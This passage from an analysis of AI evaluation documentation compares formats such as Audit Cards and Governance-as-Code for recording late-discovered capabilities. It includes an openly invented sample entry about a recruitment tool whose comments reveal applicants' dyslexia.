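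*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a record of the circumstances of a test. An audit card records who the testers were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed the work. It also records their assumptions, the reasons for their choices, and the limits of the findings. One field lists the test's obsolescence criteria, which are changes after which readers should stop relying on it, such as heavy fine-tuning or a new component. Another records whether the testers will repeat the test, and when or after what event. The paper's examples of obsolescence all involve a change to the system or its use, so a better prompt would not obviously qualify, but testers could add "publication of a method that raises the score by ten points".

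Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on these elements, from 0 for no information to 2 for full information, and the average was 0.86. The reports did fairly well on what the testers had examined (1.25) and badly on access and resources (0.35) and on how the testers were chosen and paid (0.15). Four Google documents scored between 0.56 and 1.44, so even one company's reports did not consistently contain the same information. The reports most often lacked the information a reader needs to tell whether a failed test reflects a weak model or a short deadline.

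### Checks that run automatically

*Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) turns the AI Act's high-risk requirements into 43 pass-or-fail criteria that software applies before release, at release and during use. Each check stores its result under the relevant article of the Act. One group of checks looks for five signals that a risk assessment is out of date: a shift in the system's answers, a change in the documents it searches, an edited prompt, a new fine-tuned component, and a new capability, which testers look for every month. The mildest signals trigger an automatic robustness test within 4 hours, and more serious ones also trigger a staff review within 48 hours. A new capability triggers a full reassessment even if the system has not changed, which is more than the Act requires.

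The software needs numbers where the law has words such as "appropriate". For robustness, Paul and Nandy set the minimum pass rate as max(F, B − d). B is the rate that the provider claimed in its technical file, d is the largest drop it will tolerate, and F is a floor based on published results. If the recruitment company claimed that its tool resists 95% of attacks and allowed a drop of 3 points, with a floor of 90%, the tool would have to resist 92%. An inspector can see and dispute all three numbers. However, a company that claimed 91% would only have to reach 90%, so a company can lower its required rate, down to the floor, by claiming less.

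The checks were tried at two unnamed companies, on a chatbot that gives regulated advice and a generator of marketing text. Human auditors had found eight problems in the first system and four in the second, and the checks found all twelve. For the chatbot, the work took 18 hours instead of 72, including 14 hours that people spent reviewing the failures the software had flagged.

Two of the findings concern late changes. The company rebuilt the chatbot's document collection three times in six weeks, and over that period the rate of invented answers on a fixed set of 500 questions rose from 3.2% to 7.1%. The software caught the first rebuild because the collection's hash had changed, but the company never updated its existing documentation. The company's risk register listed 14 risks but left out the model's ability, gained through fine-tuning, to reason through regulations in several steps.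 These results are good, but they come from only two systems and rely on one reading of the law. Paul and Nandy also count the problems that the checks reproduced but not the false alarms.

The table compares what each format would do with the recruiter's discovery.

| Format | What would reopen the record | Where the dyslexia finding would go |
|---|---|---|
| Reward Reports | A date or trigger that the designers chose | Unexpected behaviour, and then the changelog |
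| Dynamic safety cases | An indicator that crosses its limit | The claim linked to that indicator, if anyone had written one about health |
| TechOps | A new version or an incident | The incident report, and "Known Usages" in the model's file |
| STREAM | Nothing, since it applies to a single report | A full description of the test, if someone extended the standard beyond chemistry and biology |
| Audit Cards | A planned repeat or an obsolescence criterion | A new card on the company's test |
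| Governance-as-Code | Any of five signals | The risk register |

### A sample entry

A provider could use Abraham and Bucknall's three triggers to decide when to write an entry, but not what to put in it. The following entry for the recruitment company's file combines fields from several of the formats. All the dates, identifiers and figures are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Capability | When the tool comments on a cover letter, its comments often reveal that the writer has dyslexia |
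| Dates | Found 12 June 2028, confirmed 26 June |
| Found by | A recruiter at a customer, who knew two of the applicants. Our test team confirmed it |
| Snapshot | Supplier's snapshot dated 2027-11-04, the same since launch |
| Scaffold | Tool version 1.4, with its standard instruction and name filter, and no web access |
| Budget | One attempt per letter, up to 4,000 tokens |
| Test | 100 letters by writers with dyslexia and 100 by writers without it. Two graders, who did not know which were which, read the comments |
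| Result | Comments pointed to dyslexia for 71 of the 100 writers who have it (95% interval: 61% to 79%) and for 12 of the 100 who do not (7% to 20%) |
| Effect on ranking | In 200 pairs of letters, the dyslexic version ranked lower in 130 (65%, interval 58% to 71%) |
| Earlier entry | Before release we asked the model directly about the same 100 letters by writers with dyslexia, and it identified none. That result holds only for that wording |
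| Not tested | Other languages, other health conditions, repeated attempts, longer thinking, other snapshots |
| Action | From 3 July the tool corrects spelling before the model reads a letter. On a repeat test the dyslexic version ranked lower in 104 of 200 pairs (52%, interval 45% to 59%). We have warned recruiters and told the model's provider |
| Reopen if | The snapshot, instruction or filter changes, or a user reports a similar inference about another condition |

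The entry should include both numbers from the result. If one applicant in ten has dyslexia, then among 1,000 applicants the tool would correctly suggest dyslexia for about 71 people and wrongly for about 108, so most of its hints would be false. After the repair, the interval still includes a modest disadvantage for dyslexic writers, so the company should not write that the problem is solved.

None of STREAM's 28 criteria covers the date of a discovery or the person who made it, because the standard is meant for tests that developers plan. For late discoveries, these fields would help an authority work out how long a company knew about a problem before acting, and help a customer check whether the discovery came before or after its purchase. A public version of the record could leave out the recruiter's employer and keep almost everything else.

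### Cost, false alarms and empty fields

Writing the entry might take an afternoon, but the tests behind it would take much longer because someone has to collect 200 suitable letters and pay graders. McCaslin and colleagues found that a few sentences are enough to meet many of their criteria, but that helps only a company that has already run the tests. A small firm could reasonably keep full entries for abilities that affect people's rights or safety and write one dated line for each of the others. The firm would then decide for itself which discoveries matter, and the same discretion weakens the EU's triggers.

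Automatic triggers remove some of that discretion but cause false alarms. A hash changes even when someone only corrects a comma in one document. Paul and Nandy also test eight features of the chatbot's answers for differences between groups of users, and they adjust for running eight tests at once. Even so, a company that accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm each time and runs the set every week can expect two or three false alarms a year from this check alone. If staff see too many, they may start closing alerts unread, including real ones.

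Reports from outsiders have the same problem. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found 15 discussions on Hugging Face that alleged breaches of the AI Act. One user started ten of them. Other users reported that person as spam in three, and the owners hid two. A recruiter's message about dyslexia could look much like these discussions to a busy developer, who can tell the difference only by testing the claim.

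Software can easily check that a field is filled in, but it can rarely check that the contents are true. One of Paul and Nandy's checks confirms that the model's provider has published a machine-readable summary of its training data. The chatbot passed, and would have passed even if the summary had been inaccurate. Paul and Nandy warn of "misplaced confidence" in a passing result. The scoring schemes have a similar limit by design. A clear report of a badly designed test can score well under STREAM, and an audit card earns full marks for review if the testers explain why nobody reviewed their work. McCaslin and colleagues themselves mention Volkswagen's manipulation of emissions data for its diesel cars, which a complete form would not have exposed.

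An independent tester could expose false entries by repeating the tests for a few entries chosen at random. The sample entry has enough detail for this, provided the company keeps the letters. STREAM has a related rule for dangerous abilities. The developer may leave out sensitive details if an independent body has seen them and vouches for the result.

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues propose that Hugging Face check automatically whether a model needs a statement about the AI Act, and perhaps use language models to help owners write one. This would raise the 0.033% quickly, but it might also fill thousands of cards with the general assurances that owners already write. Such checks can also be crude. In their own search, more than half of the matched records were irrelevant or not in English, largely because "AIA", an abbreviation for the Act, is also the code for the Arosi language.

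Longer records can also hide important information. STREAM counts only what is in the report itself, so that readers don't have to search other papers, but this makes reports longer. The TechOps templates refer to one another instead, which keeps each one shorter but leaves readers without the information when a link breaks or leads to a confidential file. If a system card runs to several hundred pages, almost no one may notice a new capability mentioned on page 180. A short, dated list of changes at the front would help more than another chapter, as long as each line names the snapshot and points to the full entry.
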